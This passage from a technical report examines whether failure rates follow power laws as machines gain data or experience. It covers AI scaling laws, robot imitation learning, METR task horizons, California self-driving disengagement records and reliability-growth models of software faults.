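Later studies extended the pattern, mainly for loss. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a study from the self-driving company Waymo, recount that in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found a power law for language models over seven orders of magnitude. Baniodeh and colleagues themselves use a form from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues:

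loss = floor + A × (model size)^−b₁ + B × (training examples)^−b₂

The floor exists because some of the data are unpredictable. No amount of training data lets a model predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. The error of a model of fixed size also levels off, because more examples shrink only the last term of the formula.

### Nothing guarantees a power law

In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) studied how fast the best possible learner's error can fall as it sees more data. The learner sees n random, correctly labelled examples and knows that some rule from a given class fits them. They proved that for any class with at least three rules, exactly one of three cases holds: the achievable error falls exponentially with n, falls as 1/n, or can fall arbitrarily slowly.

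Error falls exponentially with data when a model chooses from a finite list of rules. If there are 1,000 candidate rules and every wrong one fails on at least 5% of cases, the chance that a particular wrong rule fits all n examples is at most 0.95^n. The chance that at least one wrong rule fits them all is therefore at most 1,000 × 0.95^n, which is 3.5% for 200 examples and 0.02% for 300.

Error falls roughly as a power law when a model has to learn a single cut-off. If parts above some unknown length jam a machine, the cut-off must lie between the longest part that went through and the shortest that jammed. With n parts of random length, the gap between those two lengths shrinks roughly as 1/n, which is a power law with b = 1.

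When the class contains every possible rule, a learner may be unable to infer anything about new cases from the ones it has seen. Its error still approaches zero as it sees more examples, but no rate is guaranteed, because for any rate, however slow, some source of examples will repeatedly push the error above it.

With the measured exponents of 0.07 to 0.35, error falls more slowly than 1/n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the best possible learner as n grows without limit. Real networks may be far from the best, and real data sets are finite and contain wrong labels. A single source in the slowest class can also produce a power law with a small exponent, as in Hutter's model of a learner that memorises rare items. The fact that a model learns doesn't imply a power law, so researchers have to establish one by measurement for each problem.

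In the older theory of learning, the worst-case error over all sources of data falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. This can mislead readers about how fast error falls for any one source. Bousquet and colleagues point out that error may fall exponentially for every source while the worst case falls only as 1/n, because a different source is the worst at each n. Similarly, in experiments on practice, averaging people who each improve exponentially can produce something like a power law.

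The possible rates are different when some labels are wrong. Some error is then unavoidable, so *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) studies how much the error exceeds that of the best rule in the class. Depending on the class, the best guaranteed rate at which this excess falls is exponential, slightly slower than exponential, somewhat faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow.

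### From better predictions to correct answers

A model's loss can fall for a long time without changing any of its answers. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 20% and a wrong option 40%. If the right option rises to 35% while the wrong one stays at 40%, the loss on that question falls by about a third, but the model still picks the wrong option. It gets the question right only once the right option passes 40%. For this reason, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) argues that accurate forecasts need the probabilities of wrong answers as well as right ones.

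Some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly, with scores near zero in small models and much higher beyond a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced such jumps to the choice of metric. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the score can jump, as the robot arm's success at 100-step jobs did, even while accuracy per digit improves steadily. A metric that gives partial credit makes the improvement look gradual.

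Later work found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested partly trained models on two large multiple-choice exams. Accuracy and the probability of the correct answer both began to improve only once the loss on training text had dropped below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks that still show sudden changes under other metrics.

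*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition that differed only in their random seed. The models' results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. An average over many such models could improve smoothly even though each model either learned the skill or didn't. The choice of metric therefore explains some sudden jumps but not all, and a line fitted to models below a real threshold would not predict it.

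Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often task scores follow a predictable curve as a model's loss falls. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically, or showed no trend.

That 39% isn't an estimate for tasks in general, because a task will show no trend if it is too hard for every model in a study or if the models are too alike. Lourie and colleagues found that a reading task in one data set seemed to have no trend until they looked at models with a wider range of losses. They also found that another task had a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in a second study, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A curve from one set-up may therefore not hold in another,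 even for the same task.

More recent results are more encouraging for forecasting. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula links training compute directly to benchmark accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained to extend each model's record of accuracy and loss. Over 66 tasks, it beat the usual S-shaped curves by 44% on average.

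*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses one curve to predict the loss on each task's correct answers from compute, and a second, S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that loss. Its forecast for a whole benchmark was 0.3837, close to the measured score of 0.3865. But averaging over a benchmark lets errors on separate tasks cancel, and the forecast used only 17 tasks that had passed a filter.

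These successes are compatible with the failures Lourie and colleagues reported. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled conditions, but that task forecasts are generally much noisier than loss forecasts. It also notes that extra training after the main run can shift task scores substantially without changing the compute counted in the formula. Accuracy forecasts are therefore most credible when the training recipe stays fixed and even the smaller models do better than chance.

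### Robots that copy demonstrations

Robotic manipulation is a harder test of whether a data law carries over, because a robot's success depends on a chain of movements. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained robots to copy human demonstrations of pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They recorded the demonstrations in up to 32 places, each with its own object, and tested the robots in eight new places with new objects. Across the project, they collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

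Testers gave each step of a trial up to three points, and Lin and colleagues converted the total to a score between 0 and 1. The gap between the score and 1 fell roughly as a power law in the number of place–object pairs. For the mouse task, the fitted line reaches a score of 0.99 at 1,191 pairs. The measured score with 32 pairs was 0.933, so the exponent must be roughly 0.5, and halving the gap takes about four times as many pairs. At the recommended 50 demonstrations per pair, reaching 0.99 would take about 60,000 demonstrations of this one task.

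Each line is based on only six points, which Lin and colleagues said were too few to justify fitting a floor. Their forecast therefore assumes that no floor exists. The score also isn't a success rate. In the pouring task, the robot scored 0.922 but succeeded in only 85% of trials, so its failure rate was about twice the score's shortfall from 1.

More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and 64 objects, performance levelled off at about 800 of the more than 6,400 demonstrations available. Variety mattered much more than repetition, so the total number of demonstrations is a poor measure of experience here.

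In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured task success directly, but in simulation. They had a robot arm copy demonstrations of three tasks and varied how much precision each task required. The failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, and the exponent shrank as the required precision increased.

| Task | Required precision | Exponent b | Demonstrations needed to halve failures |
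|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a peg in a hole | 10 mm clearance | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| | 4 mm clearance | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Stacking slender blocks | Base 20 mm wide | 0.26 | 14 times |
| | Base 8 mm wide | 0.06 | 100,000 times |
| Rolling a ball to a target | 200 mm target radius | 0.50 | 4 times |
| | 35 mm target radius | 0.07 | 20,000 times |

If the lines continued, cutting the failure rate in the peg task tenfold would take about 25 times as many demonstrations at the loosest clearance and over 180,000 times as many at the tightest. A robotics firm that measured its learning rate on an easy version of a job could badly underestimate the data needed for the actual job.

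Xu and colleagues also propose a limit of precision for each system, about 2.35 mm of clearance for the peg. As a task approaches the limit, the demonstrations needed for a given success rate grow faster than exponentially. A camera on the robot's wrist or better demonstrations moved the limit, so new equipment can overcome a limit that more data of the same kind can't. But the researchers obtained many of the data requirements by extending the lines for failure rates, so any error in those lines also affects the limit. Each point also averages the three best test results from a single training run, which overstates the robot's performance.

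Loss is an unreliable substitute for such trials. *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports a formula that closely predicts a robot model's loss on held-out data, but Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that the error in a robot's predicted movements often did not track its success. The average error may be small even when one mistake makes the robot drop a bottle.

### Predicting traffic and driving in simulation

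Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found a closer link between loss and performance. They used 447,000 hours of driving to train 84 models, which were given five seconds of traffic and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds. The loss fell as a power law in training compute, but the curve began to flatten, and a formula with a floor fitted much better. The floor might reflect unpredictability in traffic or the limits of the data.

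An exponent for compute can't be used as an exponent for data, because the two grow at different rates. In this study, the best training set size grew as compute to the power 0.44, so doubling the data went with nearly five times the compute. If the loss fell by 5% per doubling of data along that path, it would fall by only about 2.2% per doubling of compute.

The researchers then adapted the models to drive a simulated car in 30-second runs. A run failed if the car hit something or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as compute increased, along a curve similar to the one for loss. Because the models differed mainly in scale, this is better evidence of a link between loss and failures than a comparison of unrelated designs would be.

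The results from Baniodeh and colleagues are not yet evidence of a power law for safe driving. Their compute budgets covered only a little over two orders of magnitude, which they caution is too narrow a range to establish a power law for the driving measures. A parabola fitted the distance between predicted and actual paths better than a power law did. The failure count is also not a crash rate, because it included cases where a cautious car fell behind the human driver.

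### How long a task can be

Task length has no upper limit, so using it as a measure avoids the problem that success rates have near 100%. METR times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to an AI model's success rate against those times. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates, so the trend is not an experience curve. Later models differ from earlier ones in data, compute and design, any of which could cause a steady rise over time.

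Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. Such a pattern would arise if long tasks were chains of steps in which any uncorrected mistake is fatal.

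Under this formula, the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The formula then gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

The half-life formula, which assumes a constant chance of failure per minute, fits the later Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On its original set of tasks, METR put the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, where the formula predicts about 93 minutes. Forecasts diverge even more at 99% success. The formula gives a horizon of about four minutes, while a logistic curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through both of its horizons, gives about seven seconds.

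According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord has since given up the constant failure rate and concluded that the rate declines as a task goes on. But Zhao shows that curves of this kind can't establish a decline, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose that a model has a half-life of 29 minutes on 40% of tasks of any given length and 18 hours on the rest. It would succeed at 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, as Claude Opus 4.5 does, even though its failure rate stays constant during each task. As tasks get longer, its average success rate drops quickly at first because it fails the hard ones, then more slowly because it still completes most of the easy ones.

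Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult 60-minute task. Zhao compared single and repeated successes in METR's records. For five leading models in the older release, the results are evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or declines on average. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human task times. Zhao also has to assume that a long task behaves like a longer run of a short one, which can't be tested with these records.

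Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that a model's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. An 80% success rate may therefore mean that a model nearly always succeeds at most tasks and nearly always fails at the others. Retrying would then help much less than it helped the robot arm.

### Chosen examples and experience in use

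The exponent for image recognition, 0.31, is close to the exponent of about 0.3 for defects at the car plant, but the two describe different processes. The car plant was a single organisation that carried its knowledge from one week to the next. Each point on a data-scaling curve is usually a separate model trained from scratch, and researchers choose its training examples in advance.

In most of these experiments the examples also come with the right answers and resemble the test cases. A machine at work handles mostly routine cases, and may get no feedback on whether it did the right thing. Its failures improve the model only if someone records them, works out what should have happened and retrains it. Ten thousand more hours in one warehouse may add little, just as extra demonstrations in familiar places did little to improve Lin and colleagues' robots.

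Waymo's data set illustrates the difference. It came from the company's own vehicles but contained only miles that human safety drivers had driven manually. The researchers also filtered it for interesting and varied situations, since most driving is in a straight line. Within the data set, ten miles of observing other road users improved the models as much as two or three miles of demonstration by the vehicle's own driver.

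*Teach and Grow* (2026) finds the same gap in robotics. Existing scaling laws mostly describe how a robot improves with more data before deployment, more varied training, or more computation during a single attempt. They do not directly describe how a robot improves as it keeps turning experience on the job into lasting skills.

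## Do interventions fall as vehicles and robots gain experience in use?

Interventions per mile have fallen for most self-driving test fleets with usable public records, and for one fleet they fell by three-quarters between consecutive reports. It is much less clear whether the fall follows a power law, because the exponent depends heavily on where the count of experience begins. Interventions are also harder to compare over time because the vehicles, their drivers and their routes change. There is even less evidence for robots that do manual work.

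### What counts as a disengagement

California lets companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. Every year, each company must report how many miles its cars drove in autonomous mode and how often the driver took over because the technology had failed or safety required it. These takeovers are called disengagements. The number of disengagements per mile is therefore a failure rate, and could follow Wright's formula unchanged.

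Disengagements, in which control passes from the car to the driver, are loosely defined. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, sorted companies' disengagement reports by cause. Nissan logged a frozen software module and a car that failed to detect the vehicle ahead, while Waymo logged takeovers for "a recklessly behaving road user". The car started all of Volkswagen's disengagements, but only about half of Waymo's, with the driver starting the rest. Bosch and GM Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, listed all of theirs as planned tests, although Banerjee and colleagues took this to mean that the tests were planned but the disengagements occurred naturally.

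### A million miles in California

Banerjee and colleagues used records from September 2014 to November 2016. These cover 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 autonomous miles and 5,328 disengagements, or about one every 210 miles. Waymo drove 95% of the miles but had only 9% of the disengagements.

Banerjee and colleagues plotted each car's disengagements per mile against cumulative miles, with both on logarithmic scales. The correlation was −0.87, so a straight line, which would indicate a power law, accounts for about three-quarters of the variation. But the plot pools all the manufacturers, and much of the slope may come from differences between them. In the first round of reports, Waymo already had one disengagement per 1,244 miles, while Volkswagen, the next best, had one per 57. A firm that starts out better and drives far more will pull the pooled line downward even if no firm improves.

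Following each manufacturer separately avoids this problem. Banerjee and colleagues drew a line for each manufacturer but did not list the slopes. The exponents below are rough estimates from their totals for the two reporting periods, using Duane's formula for total failures and counting each firm's experience from zero when its reports begin.

| Manufacturer | Disengagements per 1,000 miles, first report | Second report | Exponent b |
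|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Nissan | 71 | 7.1 | 0.82 |
| GM Cruise | 473 | 15 | 0.79 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 589 | 499 | 0.13 |
| Bosch | 668 | 1,467 | −0.66 |
| Delphi | 24 | 54 | −1.03 |

Four of the six companies improved, and three of those improved faster per doubling of experience than the car plant, whose exponent was about 0.3. Intervention rates at the other two, Bosch and Delphi, more than doubled. Each exponent is calculated from only two totals, so the table shows the direction of change but not the shape of the curve. Cruise drove just 285 miles in its first period, so a few bad days could have determined its starting rate.

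Banerjee and colleagues noticed that manufacturers with high intervention rates seemed to improve more over the same number of miles, and suggested that testing had removed the easy faults first. A power law would produce this pattern anyway, because it ties improvement to each doubling of experience. A firm that has driven a few hundred miles can double its experience in a week, while Waymo at the end of 2016 needed another million miles to do so.

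### Where does Waymo's experience begin?

Waymo reported 341 disengagements in 424,332 miles and then 123 in 635,868 miles, a 76% fall in the rate. Chance can't explain the fall, which is still about 70% to 80% after allowing for random variation in the counts. Calculating an experience curve's exponent also requires a figure for cumulative experience at each point, and several choices are defensible.

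| How experience is counted | Exponent b | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Duane's formula, starting from zero | 0.66 | 37% |
| Each period placed at its midpoint | 1.1 | 55% |
| Each period placed at its end | 1.6 | 66% |
| Midpoints, with 700,000 earlier miles added | 3.1 | 88% |

Placing each period at its midpoint treats the average rate as the rate halfway through. This is inaccurate for the first period if experience began at zero, because a power law would put most of the failures in the first miles. Duane's formula allows for this and gives a much lower exponent. Placing each period at its end instead reduces the apparent ratio of experience between periods from 3.5 to 2.5, so the same improvement looks steeper.

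The largest change comes from counting the miles Google drove before California's reports began. The company said in April 2014 that its cars had driven nearly 700,000 miles on their own. With those miles included, experience grew by only about 58% between the two midpoints, so a 76% fall requires an exponent above 3. The same question of what to count as experience applies to simulated miles and to miles driven in other states.

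A learning rate of 88% per doubling would be far higher than any recorded for costs, factories or tested machines. Miles driven were probably not the main cause of the improvement. Waymo's engineers were rewriting software and changing sensors throughout, and much of that work would have gone on however far the cars drove. Airline risk also fell too fast for accumulated flying to explain it.

### Forecasting the next disengagement

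Predicting later disengagements is a harder test than fitting a line to past ones. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied eight reliability-growth models, including Duane's, to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, they used every model to predict the median distance to the next one from the distances between earlier ones.

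Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Of the five with reported results, the most optimistic was the Goel–Okumoto model, in which the failure rate falls exponentially toward zero as testing removes a finite number of faults. The best calibrated was the Musa–Okumoto model, in which the rate falls as 1/(n + n₀), a power law with an offset of n₀ and an exponent of exactly 1. Waymo's record therefore fits a decline that slows in percentage terms better than one that removes the same percentage every thousand miles.

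Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated the models by correcting each model's new forecasts for the errors in its earlier ones. For example, if the actual distance had been shorter than the predicted median well over half the time, the correction would shorten the next prediction. This removed most of the bias, and four of the five models then roughly agreed. Goel–Okumoto remained too optimistic and was less accurate than the others after about the 400th disengagement.

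Four different formulas gave similar forecasts once corrected, which weakens the case for any particular curve. Each forecast also covers only the next disengagement, and the formulas can differ little over such a short span. Waymo had reported monthly totals instead of the distance between disengagements, so Zhao and colleagues had to place each month's disengagements at random points along that month's miles. They repeated the random placement to see whether it affected the results.

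Their best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If disengagements occur at random, the average distance is about 1.44 times the median, which gives roughly 0.09 to 0.10 disengagements per 1,000 miles. That is half the rate in Waymo's second report.

### Four firms over two more years

From December 2017, the reports gave the date of each disengagement. Two studies used the first two years of these dated records, up to November 2019, for the four firms that tested most. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) compared several curves. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) estimated a steady monthly percentage change in each firm's disengagements per mile. The data are almost seven years old and describe none of the vehicles now on the road.

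| Firm | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Disengagement rates fell at both Cruise and Pony AI. At 7% a month, Cruise's rate would have fallen by about 82% over the two years. Pony AI's estimated decline is steeper but based on less data. Hong and colleagues found that all of its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two vehicles that drove very little. Those few disengagements over very few miles made the starting rate extremely high, about 10 per 1,000 miles, which made the later fall larger.

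Waymo's estimate is −0.021 a month on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.016. The estimate is only 1.3 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. Pan and colleagues first calculated a smaller standard error, 0.011, by assuming that disengagements varied from month to month only as independent random events would. Disengagements actually varied about twice as much as that, perhaps because the routes or the fleet changed, so the larger standard error is appropriate. With it, the estimate is consistent with anything from a 72% fall to a 28% rise over 24 months.

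That doesn't show that Waymo had stopped improving. Suppose it began the period with 1.5 million miles of experience. Another 2.7 million would multiply the total by 2.8, and a power law with the car plant's exponent of 0.3 would lower the rate by 27% over the two years. An exponent of 0.66 would lower it by about half. Both declines lie well inside the interval, so two years of data from a fleet driving more than a million miles a year were not enough to confirm or reject an ordinary experience curve.

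The comparison of curves was also inconclusive. Hong and colleagues scored each formula with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a curve fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. A Gompertz curve, under which the failure rate eventually falls almost exponentially, scored best for Waymo and Cruise. A Weibull curve scored best for Pony AI, and the best model for Zoox reduced to a constant rate. But Waymo's three scores were within one point of one another, and differences of less than about two points mean little. With the published parameters, the failure rate on Waymo's curve rises for about eight months before it declines, which helps explain why Pan and colleagues found no clear trend.

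For Waymo and Pony AI, a flexible curve with no fixed formula scored much better than any of the three formulas. Progress at those firms was probably too uneven for any smooth law to describe. Hong and colleagues did not include Duane's power law in their comparison.

Both studies also track improvement by date rather than by the fleet's cumulative miles, so neither tests for an experience curve. They use miles only to convert counts into rates.

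Joining the two periods gives a rough check on the Waymo exponent. Waymo's intervention rate was 0.19 per 1,000 miles in the second report that Banerjee and colleagues used, and it averaged 0.083 over the two later years. A power law through the midpoints of those periods has an exponent of 0.6 to 0.7, whether Waymo drove no miles or 700,000 in the year between them. Including the 700,000 miles Waymo drove before the first report raises the exponent to between 0.9 and 1.1. The starting point matters less as the record grows, but here it still changes the estimated fall per doubling of cumulative miles from about 35% to about 50%.

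### Why the measure drifts

All these calculations depend on a disengagement meaning the same thing throughout the record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) give several reasons to doubt this in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A driver who doesn't yet trust the car may take over when nothing is wrong, or because the ride is uncomfortable. The same driver may miss a dangerous moment that passes without harm. As the car improves, drivers are likely to pay less attention and assume it can cope, so interventions could fall faster than failures.

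Banerjee and colleagues found that test drivers at Waymo and Mercedes-Benz took longer to react as cumulative miles increased. The correlations were weak (0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz), so miles account for less than 4% of the variation in reaction times.

Companies also differ in what they report, because California's rule lets each one decide what counts as a failure or a threat to safe operation. Waymo had 18 disengagements for every accident and Cruise 20, while Nissan had 135 and Delphi 572. The ratios for Nissan and Delphi are very uncertain because each had only one accident, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that companies were recording events of different severity. A company that tightens or relaxes its definition will change the shape of its curve even if the car stays the same.

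Routes affect the disengagement rate as much. A company can lower its rate by driving on quiet suburban roads. If it moves into a city centre once the suburbs have become easy, its rate can rise even though the move is a sign of progress. Mature vehicles may also drop out of the data altogether, because a car with nobody in the driver's seat has no disengagements to report.

Suppose a fleet drives half its miles on easy roads, with 0.02 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and half on hard ones, with 0.18. The average is 0.10. The engineers then halve both rates, and the company moves all the easy driving to a service without safety drivers. Only the hard miles remain in the test programme, at 0.09 per 1,000. The reported rate has fallen by only 10%, although the cars disengage half as often on both kinds of road.

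In slides for their study, Banerjee and colleagues noted that BMW, Ford, Tesla, Honda and Volkswagen had moved away from testing in California by the 2017 reports, and that disengagements per mile had stopped falling. The change in who was testing, and where, could partly explain why the fall stopped.

Accidents are a useful check because they depend less on how cautious the safety driver is. Waymo had 9 in the first reporting period and 16 in the second, or one per 47,000 miles and then one per 40,000. At a constant rate, the expected split would have been 10 and 15. The counts are small enough to be consistent with a fall of almost half in the accident rate, but not with one of 76%, so disengagements and accidents did not improve together. Most of the accidents in the data were minor, low-speed collisions, often because another driver misread what the test car would do. Fixing the faults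 that made safety drivers take over may have done little to prevent those collisions.

Zhao and colleagues accept disengagement trends as a tool for planning tests but reject them as evidence of safety. Their objection would hold even if the data were clean, because companies update the software repeatedly and a downward trend does not guarantee that each update is an improvement. A forecast made just after an update extrapolates from older versions, so it cannot reflect a new fault until that fault causes a failure.

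### Robots that practise on the job

There are no public reports like California's for robot arms in factories, cafés and homes, and the evidence comes mainly from the companies that build them. In November 2025 the American robotics company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The robots practised tasks such as making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. They learned from demonstrations, their own attempts, and corrections from people who took over by remote control when an attempt was going wrong.

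The company reported that on some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. These robots improved by using the results of their own work, including their mistakes, unlike the models trained from scratch in data-scaling experiments. Their improvement is therefore closer to a factory's learning by doing.

Throughput is a poorer guide to reliability than it seems. If a robot's success rate rises from 80% to 90%, it fails half as often per attempt, but at the same speed it completes only 12.5% more jobs per hour. To double its throughput, it must also make attempts about 1.8 times as fast. Because of those extra attempts, its failures per hour fall by only 11%. If every failure needs a person, the labour cost of interventions hardly changes per robot-hour, though it falls by more than half per finished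 job.

A comparison before and after practice gives only two points, too few to show a curve, and the exponent again depends on which earlier experience is counted. Suppose the model has learned from 10,000 hours of demonstrations across many tasks, including 20 hours of the task in question, and then halves its failure rate on that task by practising it for 100 hours. If all the hours count, experience has grown by 1% and the exponent is about 70, which is absurd. If only hours on this task count, experience has grown sixfold and the exponent is 0.39. Whether to count Waymo's earlier miles is the same problem on a smaller scale.

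Researchers could settle the question by keeping the task, the robot and the rule for stepping in unchanged while measuring failures at each of several doublings of practice. They would have to record about 180 failures at each doubling to distinguish a 19% fall from no change between one doubling and the next with ordinary statistical confidence. That would take about 1,800 attempts per doubling for a robot that fails once in ten attempts, and 180,000 for one that fails once in a thousand. The robot would also have to stop learning during each test, because otherwise the test itself would make up a large part of the experience whose effect it was meant to measure.

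The vehicle records come closest to having enough data to test for a power law. Waymo's 528 disengagements are enough to show a decline and to count against some formulas, but the records lack a fixed definition of a disengagement, a stable mix of roads and an agreed starting point. Researchers can repeat the robot tasks under the same conditions, but the gains reported for π*0.6 compare only two states, too few to distinguish a power law from any other pattern of improvement.

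## Why would failures follow a power law, and how far can the line be extended?

The failure rate can fall as a power law when a machine contains faults of very different frequencies and engineers fix each fault after it first causes a failure. Testing exposes the frequent faults early, and the rare ones take longer and longer to appear. This also limits how far the line can be extended. The failure rate drops below the line if the faults run out and levels off above it if some faults stay unfixed or new ones keep arriving, but early data often show no sign of either change.

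### Faults that strike at different rates

Suppose each fault causes failures at random at its own steady rate, λ, and engineers remove it completely the first time it does so. The chance that the fault is still there after T hours of testing is e^(−λT). A surviving fault adds λ to the machine's failure rate, so on average each fault contributes λ × e^(−λT), and the machine's total is

expected failure rate after T hours = sum of λ × e^(−λT) over all faults

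If N faults all have the same rate λ, the total failure rate is N × λ × e^(−λT), which declines exponentially with T. The Goel–Okumoto model, which predicted too few disengagements for Waymo, has this form.

If the rates differ, the faults that matter most at any moment are those with rates near 1/T. Faults that strike much more often than that have almost certainly gone, and much rarer ones add little to the failure rate unless there are a great many of them. A power law results when rare faults outnumber common ones in a fixed proportion. In symbols, the density of faults (the number per unit of rate) has to be proportional to λ^−(1+s) near zero, with s between 0 and 1. The sum then becomes an integral over all rates from zero upward:

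∫ λ × λ^−(1+s) × e^(−λT) dλ = constant × T^−(1−s)

The exponent b is therefore 1 − s. An exponent of 0.4, in the middle of the range for Duane's plots, requires s = 0.6, so there are about four times as many faults with each tenfold drop in rate. At s = 0, every tenfold range of rates contains the same number of faults, and the failure rate falls as 1/T. This decline is close to the Musa–Okumoto curve, the best calibrated of the models that Zhao and colleagues tried on Waymo's record.

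A machine with 1,365 faults illustrates the pattern. One fault causes a failure every 10 hours on average, 4 each cause one every 100 hours, 16 every 1,000, 64 every 10,000, 256 every 100,000 and 1,024 every million. The table compares this machine with one that has the same number of faults and the same initial failure rate, 166 per 1,000 hours, but whose faults are all equally frequent.

| Test hours | Failures per 1,000 hours, mixed rates | Failures per 1,000 hours, equal rates |
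|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 166 |
| 100 | 39 | 164 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 147 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 49 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 0.0009 |
| 1 million | 0.38 | practically 0 |
| 10 million | 0.00005 | practically 0 |

With mixed rates, the failure rate falls by a factor of about 2.5 for each tenfold increase in testing, up to about 10,000 hours. On a log-log plot, this decline is a nearly straight line with a slope of 0.4. With equal rates, the machine barely improves for 1,000 hours and then becomes almost perfect.

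### How widely do fault rates vary?

The best-known evidence on how widely fault rates vary is Edward Adams's 1984 study of service records for IBM's software. Adams, who worked at IBM, estimated that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Customers still ran into such faults because many of them ran the same programs at once. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from fixing the few that caused failures often, which users found early.

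Adams described the spread in fault rates with a power law. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) reports that Mullen later fitted the same data better with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. The width of that bell curve, σ, was between 2.56 and 3.51 for five IBM products. At σ = 3, the middle two-thirds of the faults differ in rate by a factor of up to about 400.

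The structure of a program may explain why the spread is so wide. If a piece of code runs only after ten yes-or-no decisions, each equally likely to go either way, it runs about once in 1,000 uses, and a fault in it can cause failures no more often than that. In real programs some branches are much more likely than others, so the rates vary even after the same number of decisions. Each rate is a product of many varying probabilities, and such products tend toward a log-normal distribution. In simulations by Bishop and Bloomfield, σ grew with the square root of the number of decisions and reached 3 at about 13 decisions.

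They checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. The rates at which its blocks of code ran were close to log-normal, with a σ of about 2.4 or 2.5. The 28 known faults they tested were in blocks that ran about as often as the rest, though that is too few faults to rule out a moderate difference.

If fault rates are log-normal, the failure rate follows a power law only approximately. At σ = 3, the exponent might be about 0.5 over one tenfold increase in testing, 0.7 over the next and 0.9 over the one after that. A record that covers a single tenfold increase would look straight on a log-log plot, and a forecast from it would be too pessimistic.

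### When the faults run out

A density proportional to λ^−(1+s) also implies infinitely many faults with rates near zero, even though their combined failure rate is finite. A machine with a finite number of faults can therefore follow the power law only for a while.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out how fast the failure rate must fall in that case. For a given T, the contribution λ × e^(−λT) is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that on average, so N faults leave an expected failure rate of at most

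N / (eT)

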